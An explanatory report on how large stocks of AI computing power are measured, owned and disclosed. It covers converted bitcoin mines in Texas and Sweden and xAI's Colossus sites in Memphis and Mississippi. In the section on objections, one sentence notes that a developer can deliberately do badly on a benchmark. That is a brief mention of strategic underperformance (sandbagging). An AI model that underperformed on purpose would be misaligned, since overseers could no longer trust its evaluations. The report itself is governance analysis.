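# Monitoring and reporting large stocks of AI computing power across mixed and converted data centres

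## What a compute stock is and why anyone counts it

Companies train and run large AI models on AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which they install by the thousand in data centres. A compute stock is the set of AI chips at one site, or in the hands of one owner or country, measured by the computing power those chips could deliver. Some governments have tried to make owners declare large stocks, and researchers outside government estimate the same quantities from public evidence. Many stocks are harder to count because the chips sit in converted buildings or belong to a company other than the one using them. Chips run in former bitcoin mines and in a former factory in Memphis, companies rent them to one another, and a site's tenant or hardware can change after someone has recorded it.

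### Stocks and training runs

"Compute" can mean hardware or the work that hardware does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the work to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a compute stock corresponds to the car's top speed. Engineers measure the work in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and the speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, advises legislators to write "FLOP" for the quantity so that nobody mistakes it for a rate.

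Regulators can set a threshold for a training run or for a stock of computing equipment. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its main threshold for models at 10^26. These run thresholds apply to one model and its developer. A stock threshold applies to equipment, whatever its holder does with it, and regulators can set it in operations per second, chips or megawatts. The same US order set one for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second.

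Time connects the two. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated peak speed of 1.6 × 10^20 eight-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page. (Epoch AI is a research group that estimates AI computing power from satellite images, permits and chip sales.) To perform 10^26 operations at that speed takes:

10^26 ÷ (1.6 × 10^20) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days.

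No real training run keeps every chip at its peak. If the site sustained 40% of its peak, an illustrative figure, the run would take 18 days, and reaching the EU's 10^25 threshold would take under two. Training with sixteen-bit numbers would roughly double those times. These estimates also apply only if the whole site works on one model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that operators often split a site between users or run many jobs in parallel.

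By the same arithmetic, a small stock of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak would need about 146 days to reach 10^25 operations. A stock threshold set with giant sites in mind will therefore miss some training runs that the EU's law covers, while a giant site that only answers chatbot queries may never host such a run. A rule on stocks therefore can't replace a rule on training runs, or vice versa. One advantage of regulating stocks is that chips can be physically counted, whereas there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, while the EU also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

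### Four units that disagree

The difficulty with stocks is what to count them in. FLOP/s is the basic unit, but a chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it handles, so a figure without a number format means little. Epoch AI uses eight-bit operations and converts the result into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the H100's data-sheet figure of 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second, which assumes a shortcut that most AI work does not use, and halves it:

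H100e = peak eight-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15).

US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's speed, so TPP is about the same whichever number format is used. For the same reason, using TPP instead of H100e rarely changes how two chips compare, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

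Both figures are theoretical and leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal when a model is serving users. Epoch AI built an index that includes these factors and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while capacity measured in eight-bit operations had grown 2.6 times (*Data Insights*).

The fourth unit, megawatts of IT power, is the electricity available to the computers. It is the easiest unit to infer from outside a building and the least informative about what the building can compute. It is also easy to confuse with a site's total power, which Epoch AI assumes is, at peak, 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others. A "100 MW data centre" might therefore have anything from 71 to 100 MW for its computers, depending on who owns it and whether the figure refers to total or IT power.

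The table lists IT power and compute for six sites. The figures come from Epoch AI's list of the largest sites in late November 2026, the Horinger page, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, and a September 2026 copy of the group's site data that Globaia (2026) published. The last column is a simple division.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
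| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Microsoft SAT14, Texas | Nvidia H100, B300 | 47 | 45,000 | 960 |

Horinger and Zhangbei are within a megawatt of each other in power, but Horinger has two and a half times the compute because Zhangbei uses the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute. Chip counts are even more misleading. SAT14 has about 26,000 chips to Zhangbei's roughly 213,000 and less than a third of the power, yet it is the larger stock in H100e. A reporting threshold of 50,000 chips or 100 MW would cover Zhangbei but miss SAT14.

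Chip age has a similar effect within a single site. SAT14's first chips were 13,000 H100s on 19 MW. In 2026 Microsoft added slightly fewer B300s, a newer model, on 28 MW. The new chips provide about two and a half times as much compute as the original ones, so a 2024 record of the site's compute would now be too low by a factor of more than three.

### Whose compute it is

Four companies could reasonably be called the owner of the compute at Stargate Abilene. Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, according to Datacenter Observer, an online directory, and heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* also places the site on Lancium's campus. Crusoe develops the buildings and leases them out. Oracle owns the chips. OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle both owns the hardware and sells its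 use as a cloud service, but different companies can fill those two roles. At a site in Vineland, New Jersey, Nebius owns the chips and Microsoft is the likely user, according to the copy of the data that Globaia published. Microsoft rents computing power to others, so the final user there could be a customer that neither the landlord nor Nebius has ever dealt with.

The arrangement can also change within a single site. According to Lockwood, who keeps a public list of AI sites, OpenAI and Oracle gave up six planned buildings at Abilene, and Microsoft then leased those plots from Crusoe along with 700 MW of capacity. The site will therefore hold the stocks of two competing cloud companies.

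This matters for anyone writing a reporting rule, because each party knows something different. A landowner may know only the size of the grid connection. The facility operator can see how much power each tenant draws, the chip owner has the inventory, and the reseller knows who pays, though perhaps only the final user knows what the chips are computing. Counting by owner also gives quite different results from counting by user. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so a list of chip owners would barely show them. Yet OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at that date and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Who uses the chips is the hardest of these facts for outsiders to establish,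 because the contracts are often secret.

### Reasons for counting, and objections

One reason to count compute stocks is to support rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Heim argues that compute thresholds let a government find out about powerful models in time to act, because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins. A record of stocks would show where a run large enough to cross a threshold could take place. Cloud companies could also check a developer's declaration against the computing time they had sold it.

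Enforcing export controls also requires a count, to check whether chips stayed where the seller sent them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. The wide range suggests that no one can verify much once a chip has left the dealer.

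Treaty verification has only been proposed so far. Heim thinks that outside checks on computing use could one day support commitments between states, and no state could check a limit on a rival's stock without some idea of how large that stock already is. Grid planners have a more ordinary reason to count, which is that they need to know how much power data centres will use. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overheads, and typically draw 60 to 80% of that capacity on average. New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. But grid planners have little use for chip types, so a survey designed for them may not help someone worried about training runs very much.

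Companies object first that such information is commercially sensitive. Heim replies that a cloud provider can measure a customer's aggregate use without seeing the model's design or training data. This protects the model, but how much computing power one company rents from another, and where, stays secret only if the authority keeps the reports confidential.

Confidential returns carry a security risk because a complete list of sites, tenants and hardware would be valuable to a thief, a saboteur or a hostile state. Abilene alone represents an estimated $31 billion of investment. The risk is lower for the largest sites, whose street addresses and satellite pictures are already public, than for small sites and the identity of tenants, where an official list would contain information that isn't public.

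Heim responds to concerns about cost by arguing that training compute is cheap to calculate and that high thresholds spare small firms and universities, because a run ten times as large costs roughly ten times as much. Chip owners presumably have an inventory already. Reporting would be a heavier burden for a landlord or reseller that had to find out what its tenants were doing.

The most serious objection is that compute is a poor proxy for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training budgets every nine months, so a given capability needs less and less compute. The paper proposes using a threshold to select models for closer examination, and updating it. Heim adds that a developer who trains with less compute to escape a rule will generally get a weaker model, whereas a developer can deliberately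 do badly on a benchmark.

These replies work well for training runs but only partly for stocks, because a stock is less directly tied to any particular model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers. Most large stocks are therefore probably not training frontier models at any given moment. The case for counting them anyway is that their use can change quickly. For example, Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a site that its competitor SpaceXAI built and still owns.

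### Scale, growth and ageing thresholds

By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that 16 million of these were running, because a new chip takes about three months to install. In September 2026 the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked held 13.9 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts their share of the world total at 44%, which implies a total of roughly 32 million. Growth of 2.6 times a year from the 16 million running at the end of 2025 would give 30 million by the same month. Both estimates rest on the same chip-sales data, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Epoch AI's range for the share, as of December, is 30 to 79%, and a similar range in September would put the total anywhere from 18 to 46 million.

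According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Much of this growth comes from newer chip designs. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled.

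The computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months. In August 2024 the largest had 80,000 H100e. Horinger has that much today and is about a twentieth the size of Colossus 2. A threshold set in H100e that covered only the world's leading site in 2024 would now cover a middling one, and each year it would cover more owners whose stocks are by then unremarkable. A threshold set in megawatts would miss growth that comes from more efficient chips. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, so an owner who replaces A100s with B200s can triple a stock without using more power or getting closer to the threshold.

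Heim's treatment of run thresholds gives a reason to be cautious about raising a stock threshold as hardware gets cheaper. What 10^26 operations can produce changes only with better algorithms, not with cheaper hardware, and better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. A regulator who raised a stock threshold merely to keep the number of reports steady would exempt increasingly capable stocks from reporting.

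A relative threshold avoids the need for periodic revision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses one for research, set at 1% of the leading system. Under that rule, the threshold would have been 1,000 H100e in September 2024 and nearly 15,000 in November 2026. However, applying the rule requires knowing the size of the leading system, which its owner may not disclose. A stock of 10,000 H100e, below the November 2026 threshold, could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five months.

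## Bitcoin mines converted to AI data centres

A bitcoin mine can draw hundreds of megawatts and hold no AI compute. Its chips, known as ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), can do only the cryptographic calculation that miners use to compete for new coins, so the mine's stock in H100e is zero. Once the owner installs AI chips, the stock can rise to around 200,000 H100e while the address, substation and power contract stay the same. Two listed miners, Core Scientific and IREN, are converting large sites in Texas. Because they have to inform shareholders, the public record of their work is fairly good, though it covers megawatts much better than chips.

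### Why miners convert

Mining income has fallen. In April 2024 the bitcoin network halved the reward for each block of transactions, as its rules require about every four years. The corrected accounts in Core Scientific's *Form 10-Q/A* show the effect on one company. In the first half of 2024 its own mining earned $99 million more than it cost. In the third quarter of 2025 it earned $57.4 million and cost $59.4 million. ABC Money's *Bitcoin Mining Was Supposed to Be Dead, Then AI Compute Changed Everything* (2026) puts listed miners' average cost per coin in early 2026 at $79,995, when coins sold for $67,000 to $70,000. ABC Money is not a specialist source, but Core Scientific's accounts also show a loss on mining in the third quarter of 2025.

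AI tenants provide steadier income than bitcoin mining. Wholesale leases often run for ten years or more, according to Core Scientific's *Form 10-K* (2025), and tenants usually pay for the power they reserve whether or not they use it. In July 2026 the chip designer AMD agreed to support 15-year leases on 530 MW, which Core Scientific (2026) valued at more than $14 billion, or about $1.8 million per megawatt per year. In the third quarter of 2026, AI tenants provided $215.4 million of Core Scientific's $232.9 million revenue, up from $15.0 million of $81.1 million a year earlier, according to the company's November results (Core Scientific, 2026).

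The miner mainly brings a grid connection to the deal. Core Scientific says a large data centre typically takes 18 to 24 months from the choice of a site to switching on, excluding the wait for the utility. Utilities now also demand collateral and minimum monthly payments before they reserve power, partly to stop speculators from hoarding it. A miner has already been through this process. At Pecos, in west Texas, Core Scientific started its first AI hall in early 2026 and expects to hand over capacity in the first half of 2027. At the new sites it is considering, the first power might arrive between late 2028 and 2030.

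Much of the rest of a mine is of little use to an AI tenant. At some older sites, Core Scientific has demolished mining equipment and structures to make room. It expects to spend $11 million to $12 million per megawatt on the AMD sites, or about $6 billion for the 530 MW.

### What the owner has to replace

Mining machines tolerate conditions that AI chips do not. Fans and outside air can cool them, they exchange very little data, and if the power fails for an hour, the miner loses only an hour's income. A tenant training a model needs fast links between thousands of chips, and a power failure can erase any progress since the last saved copy. For a company serving customers, a power failure also interrupts the service. So a full conversion usually adds backup generators and batteries, dense networking and a new cooling system.

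The power density of AI racks determines how they are cooled. Core Scientific puts the load of a traditional data-centre rack at 5 to 15 kilowatts, and that of an AI rack at 50 to more than 100 kilowatts. Figures from IREN (2025) imply an even higher load. Its planned liquid-cooled building at Prince George, British Columbia, has 10 MW of IT power for just over 4,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip. A standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so each rack accounts for about 160 kilowatts, including its share of the networking and other equipment. Air cannot remove that much heat from a single rack, so the builders pipe liquid to the chips.

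Cooling and reserve capacity use up part of a site's grid connection. At the end of 2025, Core Scientific's ten sites had 1,426 MW of utility power, but the company could lease only 920 MW of it to customers for their computers. At that ratio, a 300 MW mine would support roughly 200 MW of AI hardware.

Owners have converted mines in different ways. Core Scientific refitted the mining buildings at Denton, Texas, while at Pecos it is building a new hall on the same land, next to the mine. IREN has been doing the lightest kind of refit at Prince George, replacing mining machines with air-cooled GPUs in existing halls and adding the backup power the mine lacked. Its campus at Childress, Texas, has new AI buildings beside halls built for mining. A site of that kind may run both uses for years, and even a full conversion has a mixed period. Core Scientific's stated policy is to keep mining during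 conversion mainly to meet its existing power commitments.

### Pecos: a tenant but no chips yet

Core Scientific built the Pecos mine in 2022 on about 100 acres of leased land, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*, a page in an online data centre directory. The land has two parcels, one with mining halls and a substation and the other with a field of containers of mining machines. The company finished enlarging the halls in October 2024, little more than a year before it began the conversion. The utility, Texas New-Mexico Power, could supply 300 MW at the end of 2025.

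In April 2026, Core Scientific (2026) announced that it had set the footings of the first AI hall and that the precast concrete walls were arriving. The mine was still using the 300 MW. The company had secured another 300 MW and planned to reach 1.5 GW of gross power, enough for about 1.0 GW of tenants' computers. The remaining 900 MW would come from further grid capacity and on-site generation.

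The AI hall at Pecos had no tenant in April 2026. In July, AMD agreed to lease about 380 MW across Pecos, Muskogee in Oklahoma and a new site in Hunt County, Texas. Delivery is due to begin at Pecos in the first half of 2027, and in November MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reported that the company was still on schedule. As of December 2026, Pecos has a 300 MW connection and construction is under way, but the AI hall has not yet opened.

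Ownership of the site is already split among several companies. Someone else owns the land. Core Scientific owns the buildings and leases them to AMD, with AMD paying for power, maintenance, taxes and insurance. Core Scientific's customers install and manage their own hardware, so the chips will belong to AMD or to a company that AMD brings in. AMD mainly sells chips rather than renting them out, so the final user is probably another company. Core Scientific is designing the halls for Helios, AMD's rack-sized AI system, but has published only the power capacity in megawatts, not the number of chips. The tenant at two other sites in the deal, which total about 150 MW, will be a "neocloud" (a cloud company that specialises in AI chips) that Core Scientific's chief executive did not name on the July call.

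### Childress: 650 MW of mining, then Microsoft

IREN's campus at Childress has 750 MW of grid power. In August 2025 IREN was operating 650 MW of data centres there that it had built for bitcoin mining. It was also constructing two liquid-cooled AI buildings, Horizon 1 and 2, but had not announced a customer for them. On 3 November 2025 IREN announced that Microsoft would pay about $9.7 billion over five years to use Nvidia GB300s in four Horizon buildings with a combined 200 MW of IT power.

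TechInformed reported, from a filing IREN made the same day, that Microsoft would pay 20% of each instalment in advance and that IREN would buy GPUs and related equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion, with deliveries from March 2026. In February, IREN (2026) reported that it had arranged $3.6 billion of finance which, with $1.9 billion from Microsoft, covered 95% of the cost of the GPUs. This $5.5 billion total is consistent with the Dell price. IREN therefore operates the campus, owns the buildings and buys the chips, and Microsoft either uses the capacity or resells it.

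IREN delivered the 50 MW Horizon 1 in August 2026, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026). A year earlier, it had expected to finish that building by the end of 2025. The Energy Mag reported in late August that IREN was commissioning Horizon 2 and expected to deliver the remaining two deployments in the fourth quarter.

The published terms give the chip model and the megawatts but not the number of chips, which has to be estimated from other statements. On an earnings call, IREN (2025) put the capacity of Horizon 1 and 2 at more than 38,000 GB300s. Those two buildings together have 100 MW of IT power, so four such buildings, with 200 MW, would hold about 76,000. At the higher density of the Prince George building, 450 chips per megawatt, they would hold 90,000. The lower estimate is more likely because IREN had a company-wide target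 of 140,000 GPUs for the end of 2026, and its sites in British Columbia can take a little over 60,000 of them, which leaves nearly 80,000 for Childress. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, roughly the ratio for the B300s at Microsoft's SAT14 site, 76,000 chips would equal 190,000 H100e, and 90,000 chips would equal 225,000 H100e.

Some of the mining has to stop to make room for the Horizon buildings. At Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 between total and IT power, these buildings will draw up to 280 MW. That leaves 470 MW of the campus's 750 MW for everything else, which is 180 MW less than the older halls were using. IREN's accounts show that it was retiring machines across its sites in early 2026, when it wrote off $140.4 million, mostly for decommissioned mining hardware.

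### What changes, in order, and what stays

The first public sign of a conversion may be a contract or construction work. At Childress, outsiders learned the site, customer, chip and IT power from the notice of the Microsoft contract, nine months before the first delivery. At Pecos, construction started months before there was a tenant to announce.

Building records and satellite images can also reveal conversions. In November 2024 Core Scientific registered its Denton project with the state, and the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) describes the work as "Convert bitcoin mining buildings into data centers". It gives a cost of $635 million, an area of 478,685 square feet and a completion date of December 2025. It lists the tenant as "Not Assigned", although according to MarketBeat, Denton was one of five projects that Core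 Scientific was building for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. Satellite images show new halls like the one at Pecos, but a refit inside an existing building is much harder to see.

The next sign of a conversion is new cooling and electrical equipment. Chillers and pumps appear outside halls that previously had only fans and louvres, and Epoch AI uses such equipment to estimate a site's power. Core Scientific gives lead times of 12 to 18 months for transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems, so manufacturers' order books could reveal a conversion more than a year ahead, though outsiders rarely see them. This sign is weakest where the owner keeps air cooling, as IREN did in its older halls at Prince George.

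In the United States, operators of large diesel or gas generators generally need an air permit, which creates a record of the equipment. Many mines have no backup generators, so an application for several dozen at a mine's address strongly suggests that someone plans a different use. The permit doesn't show what computing hardware is inside, and an ordinary data centre would need one too. If generators supply everyday power, as Core Scientific envisages at Pecos, the site's consumption can grow well beyond the megawatts in its utility contract, and anyone relying on the utility's figures will underestimate it.

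A converted mine has no stock of AI computing power until its chips arrive, which happens late in the process. Dell was to ship IREN's chips in instalments from March 2026. IREN had to publish the order because it was buying the chips itself. In a colocation deal, the chips go to the tenant, and the landlord's accounts show neither their delivery nor their value.

After that, the hourly pattern of electricity use should change. Miners tend to run at full power, then switch off when power prices spike or the grid operator pays them to, and Core Scientific has supply contracts that allow these interruptions. AI tenants seldom accept them. The utility and the site's operator can see the difference in the meter readings, but the public generally can't, and on a mixed site one meter may record both loads together. Core Scientific plans to stop mining altogether by the end of 2026, months before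 the first AI capacity is ready at Pecos, so the load there may fall close to zero before it recovers.

When a bitcoin mine becomes an AI data centre, its address, substation and contracted megawatts can stay the same, and the operator's name usually does too. A list of sites by power records these facts, so a converted mine would keep its place and its megawatts in a count like the one US energy statisticians have made of bitcoin mines. In August 2025, such a list would have shown Childress with 650 MW in operation and 750 MW contracted. With all four Horizon buildings running and the whole connection in use, it would show 750 MW in operation, a rise of 15%, while the site's AI compute would have gone from zero to more than twice that of Huawei's Horinger site. A reporting threshold of 100 MW would have included Childress both times and shown no difference. A rule that required the owner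 to report only increases in power would have missed most of the change.

### Boden: from megawatts to chips

A converted mine may have fewer AI chips than its power would allow. HIVE Digital Technologies, a listed Canadian miner, has used a 32 MW data centre in Boden, in northern Sweden, since 2018. According to Rallies' *HIVE Acquires 32 MW Boden Data Center, Securing 960M SEK Local Investment*, the municipal council has approved HIVE's purchase of the building from the landlord, Bodens Utvecklings AB. In October 2025, HIVE announced that it would convert a basic data centre in Boden into a liquid-cooled one with backup systems and 2,000 Nvidia GPUs (W.Media, *HIVE Digital upgrades AI Cloud infrastructure in Sweden*, 2025).

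Suppose that all 32 MW went to AI, with total power at 1.4 times IT power and chips as dense as IREN's GB300s:

32 ÷ 1.4 = 22.9 MW of IT power

22.9 × 450 = about 10,300 chips

With H100s at the density of Microsoft's SAT14, where 13,000 of them use 19 MW, the same building would hold about 15,600. The smaller number would be the larger stock, since 10,300 GB300s are worth about 26,000 H100e. HIVE's plan is for 2,000 chips. Working backwards, these need only:

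2,000 ÷ 450 × 1.4 = 6.2 MW

or about a fifth of the site. The other four-fifths could go on mining, stand idle or wait for more GPUs.

The plan may not be for the 32 MW building, because HIVE bought a second, smaller data centre in Boden in late 2023. Datacenter Forum illustrated its report on the 2,000 GPUs with a picture of the 32 MW facility. However, The Energy Mag's *HIVE Wins Approval to Buy 32 MW Sweden Data Center* reported that HIVE had given no timeline for upgrading that facility, whereas work on the October plan was to start before the end of 2025. If the chips are for the smaller building, the 32 MW site may have none yet. The 32 MW figure is therefore consistent with anything from no AI chips to more than 15,000.

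### What companies must disclose

Companies listed on a US exchange publish annual and quarterly reports. Those that use the standard domestic forms must also announce, within four business days, any major contract outside the ordinary course of business. A contract counts as major if a reasonable investor would think it important, which makes small companies more transparent than large ones. The $9.7 billion contract transformed IREN's business but was one of many supply deals for Microsoft, so searching Microsoft's filings would be a poor way to find Childress.

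The financial terms in filings sometimes reveal who supplies the chips. Microsoft is paying IREN about $1.94 billion a year for 200 MW, or $9.7 million per megawatt, while the AMD leases bring Core Scientific $1.8 million per megawatt. The difference is mostly because IREN buys the GPUs and Core Scientific does not. Anyone who knows a contract's value, length and megawatts can therefore make a good guess at whether the converted mine's owner also owns the chips.

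The megawatts need care, because Core Scientific publishes several kinds:

| Figure | MW | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross utility power | 1,426 | End of 2025 | What utilities could supply to all ten sites |
| Leasable power | 920 | End of 2025 | What remained for customers' computers |
| Contracted power | about 1,100 | July 2026 | What the CoreWeave and AMD deals cover, including a new site |
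| Billing power | 485 | End of September 2026 | What CoreWeave was paying for |

Only billing power comes close to measuring running AI hardware, and it is still uncertain because a tenant pays for reserved power before filling every rack. The company has also used "energized" to mean that power had reached a hall and that billing would generally follow within 90 days. Earlier in 2026, it had energized about 350 MW and was billing for just under 200 MW.

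Core Scientific's annual report gives the number of its mining machines to the nearest hundred (171,100 at the end of 2024 and 151,400 a year later) but measures its AI business in megawatts. The company uses megawatts because its customers pay by electrical capacity and it doesn't own the chips. No US securities rule requires a landlord to count a tenant's chips. Accounting rules do require a company to disclose how much of its revenue comes from any customer that provides 10% or more, but the company doesn't have to name the customer. Core Scientific's accounts identify such customers only by letter, though it names CoreWeave elsewhere in the report.

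Filings can also be late or wrong. When an owner commits to demolishing mining equipment, it should write down the equipment's value in its accounts, which gives outsiders an approximate date for the decision to convert. Core Scientific failed to do this. In March 2026 it corrected its accounts back to the second quarter of 2024 to show a $97.3 million write-down in the first nine months of that year. Anyone relying on write-downs to detect conversions would have learned of this one at least 17 months late. The company had by then announced the CoreWeave contracts, so the error concealed less than it otherwise would have.

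Ownership can change without any work on the site. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, which would have put the buildings and the chips inside them under one owner. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal in October. The agreement and the vote were both public because Core Scientific is a listed company.

*A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026) reported that the developer AiOnX was paying $500 million for a large stake in the bitcoin miner Genesis Digital Assets and planned to turn its mines into AI cloud facilities. If neither company has listed shares or public debt, US securities law does not require them to publish each site's megawatts, its tenants or when the first GPUs arrive. A listed tenant or supplier might mention the deal, but only if it were large enough to matter to its own investors. The owner would still need building and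 air permits. In Texas it would also have to register a project like Denton's with the state, whose reviewers check such plans for disabled access and have no reason to ask about chips.

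## The Memphis factory that became xAI's Colossus

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a closed appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months. The data centre, called Colossus, had more chips than any other AI cluster at the time. xAI was not publicly traded, so outsiders lacked the filings that make the conversions at Childress and Pecos fairly easy to follow. They worked out the site's size from Musk's posts, permit files and aerial photographs.

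### From factory to data centre in 122 days

Electrolux opened the plant in 2012 and closed it in 2020. xAI converted it into a data centre in 122 days, according to the share prospectus that SpaceX published in June 2026, four months after it bought xAI. The prospectus compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data centre on an empty site. The comparison favours xAI, which started with a finished building and did not wait for a full grid connection.

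Installing the first chips took only a small part of the time. Lockwood cites Nvidia's figure of 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. Fortune (2024) reported Musk's announcement of the 100,000 H100s at the start of September 2024, but Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* says the site came online in July. The July date may refer to the first working racks and the September date to the full 100,000.

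xAI then doubled the stock to around 200,000 chips in roughly another 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. In January 2026 Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* put the total at 230,000, including 30,000 of the newer GB200s. If a GB200 is worth about 2.5 H100e and each of the older chips one, that makes 275,000 H100e.

An annual return would have recorded this late. If xAI had had to report its stock as of 31 December each year, with three months to file, its 2023 return would have shown nothing in Memphis. The 2024 return would have reached the authority at the end of March 2025, almost seven months after Musk's announcement, and would have listed about 200,000 H100e at the site. In the meantime, xAI could have finished several very large training runs, since 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their eight-bit peak need about 15 days to perform 10^26 operations.

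Quarterly returns would have shortened the delay, but a 15-day training run can still start and finish between two of them. Training began only 19 days after the first rack arrived, so an authority that wanted to know beforehand would have needed notice when xAI ordered the chips or began work on the building.

### The turbines in Memphis

The factory's grid connection was only 8 MW, enough for perhaps 4,000 H100s, so xAI began installing gas turbines beside the building soon after the local chamber of commerce announced the project on 5 June 2024. The fullest chronology is *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC). SELC represented local groups against xAI and so is not a neutral source, but much of its account relies on public records and photographs.

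Residents were the first to notice the turbines. On 1 August SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits, and the department found none. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reported that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, later approved more than 100 MW for the site. The turbines stayed, and in January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 of them.

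On 9 April 2025 SELC and Southwings, a conservation group that organises flights, photographed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. An ordinary photograph can't show how many are running because an idle turbine looks much like a working one. On 24 April the two groups returned with a thermal camera, which detects heat, and found more than 30 running.

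The legal dispute was about whether the turbines counted as temporary. The county held that turbines on trailers needed no permit if they stayed in one place for 364 days or less, and xAI relied on that exemption. SELC argued that the federal Clean Air Act required permits anyway. SELC wrote in *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* that xAI was probably the largest industrial source of smog-forming nitrogen oxides in Memphis.

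In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that SELC represented, gave notice that it would sue. xAI then removed the turbines that its application did not cover, and in July the county approved the other 15. SELC appealed against the county's decisions, but in December the pollution control board dismissed the case as moot without ruling on whether the earlier turbines had been legal.

The critics had more success at the federal level, where the Environmental Protection Agency revised its standard for turbines in January 2026 and stated that even temporary ones need permits. Punto Informatico's *Colossus 1 e 2* reported this as a finding that xAI had generated electricity illegally. That seems too strong, since even SELC describes only a change to the general standard.

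### Colossus 2 and the power plant in Mississippi

In March 2025 the chamber of commerce announced a second xAI data centre, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, but gave no details of its power supply. In July an xAI affiliate bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. According to SELC, the first public sign of unpermitted turbines there came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* includes thermal drone footage of turbines running at the site.

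The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that it had operated 27 turbines without an air permit, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. Gizmodo gives the period as August to December 2025. If that is right, the turbines ran for about three months before the public knew. xAI again relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, and Mississippi's regulators agreed that portable turbines could run for up to a year without a permit. In March 2026 the state also approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines.

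The count kept rising, and by July regulators had found 69 temporary turbines at Southaven, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 MW. The US Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security.

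The company agreed in July to remove the 69 temporary turbines over the following year, and in November the state upheld the permit for the 41 permanent ones, which have a combined capacity of 1.2 GW (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). The NAACP's suit continues after the court refused to dismiss it.

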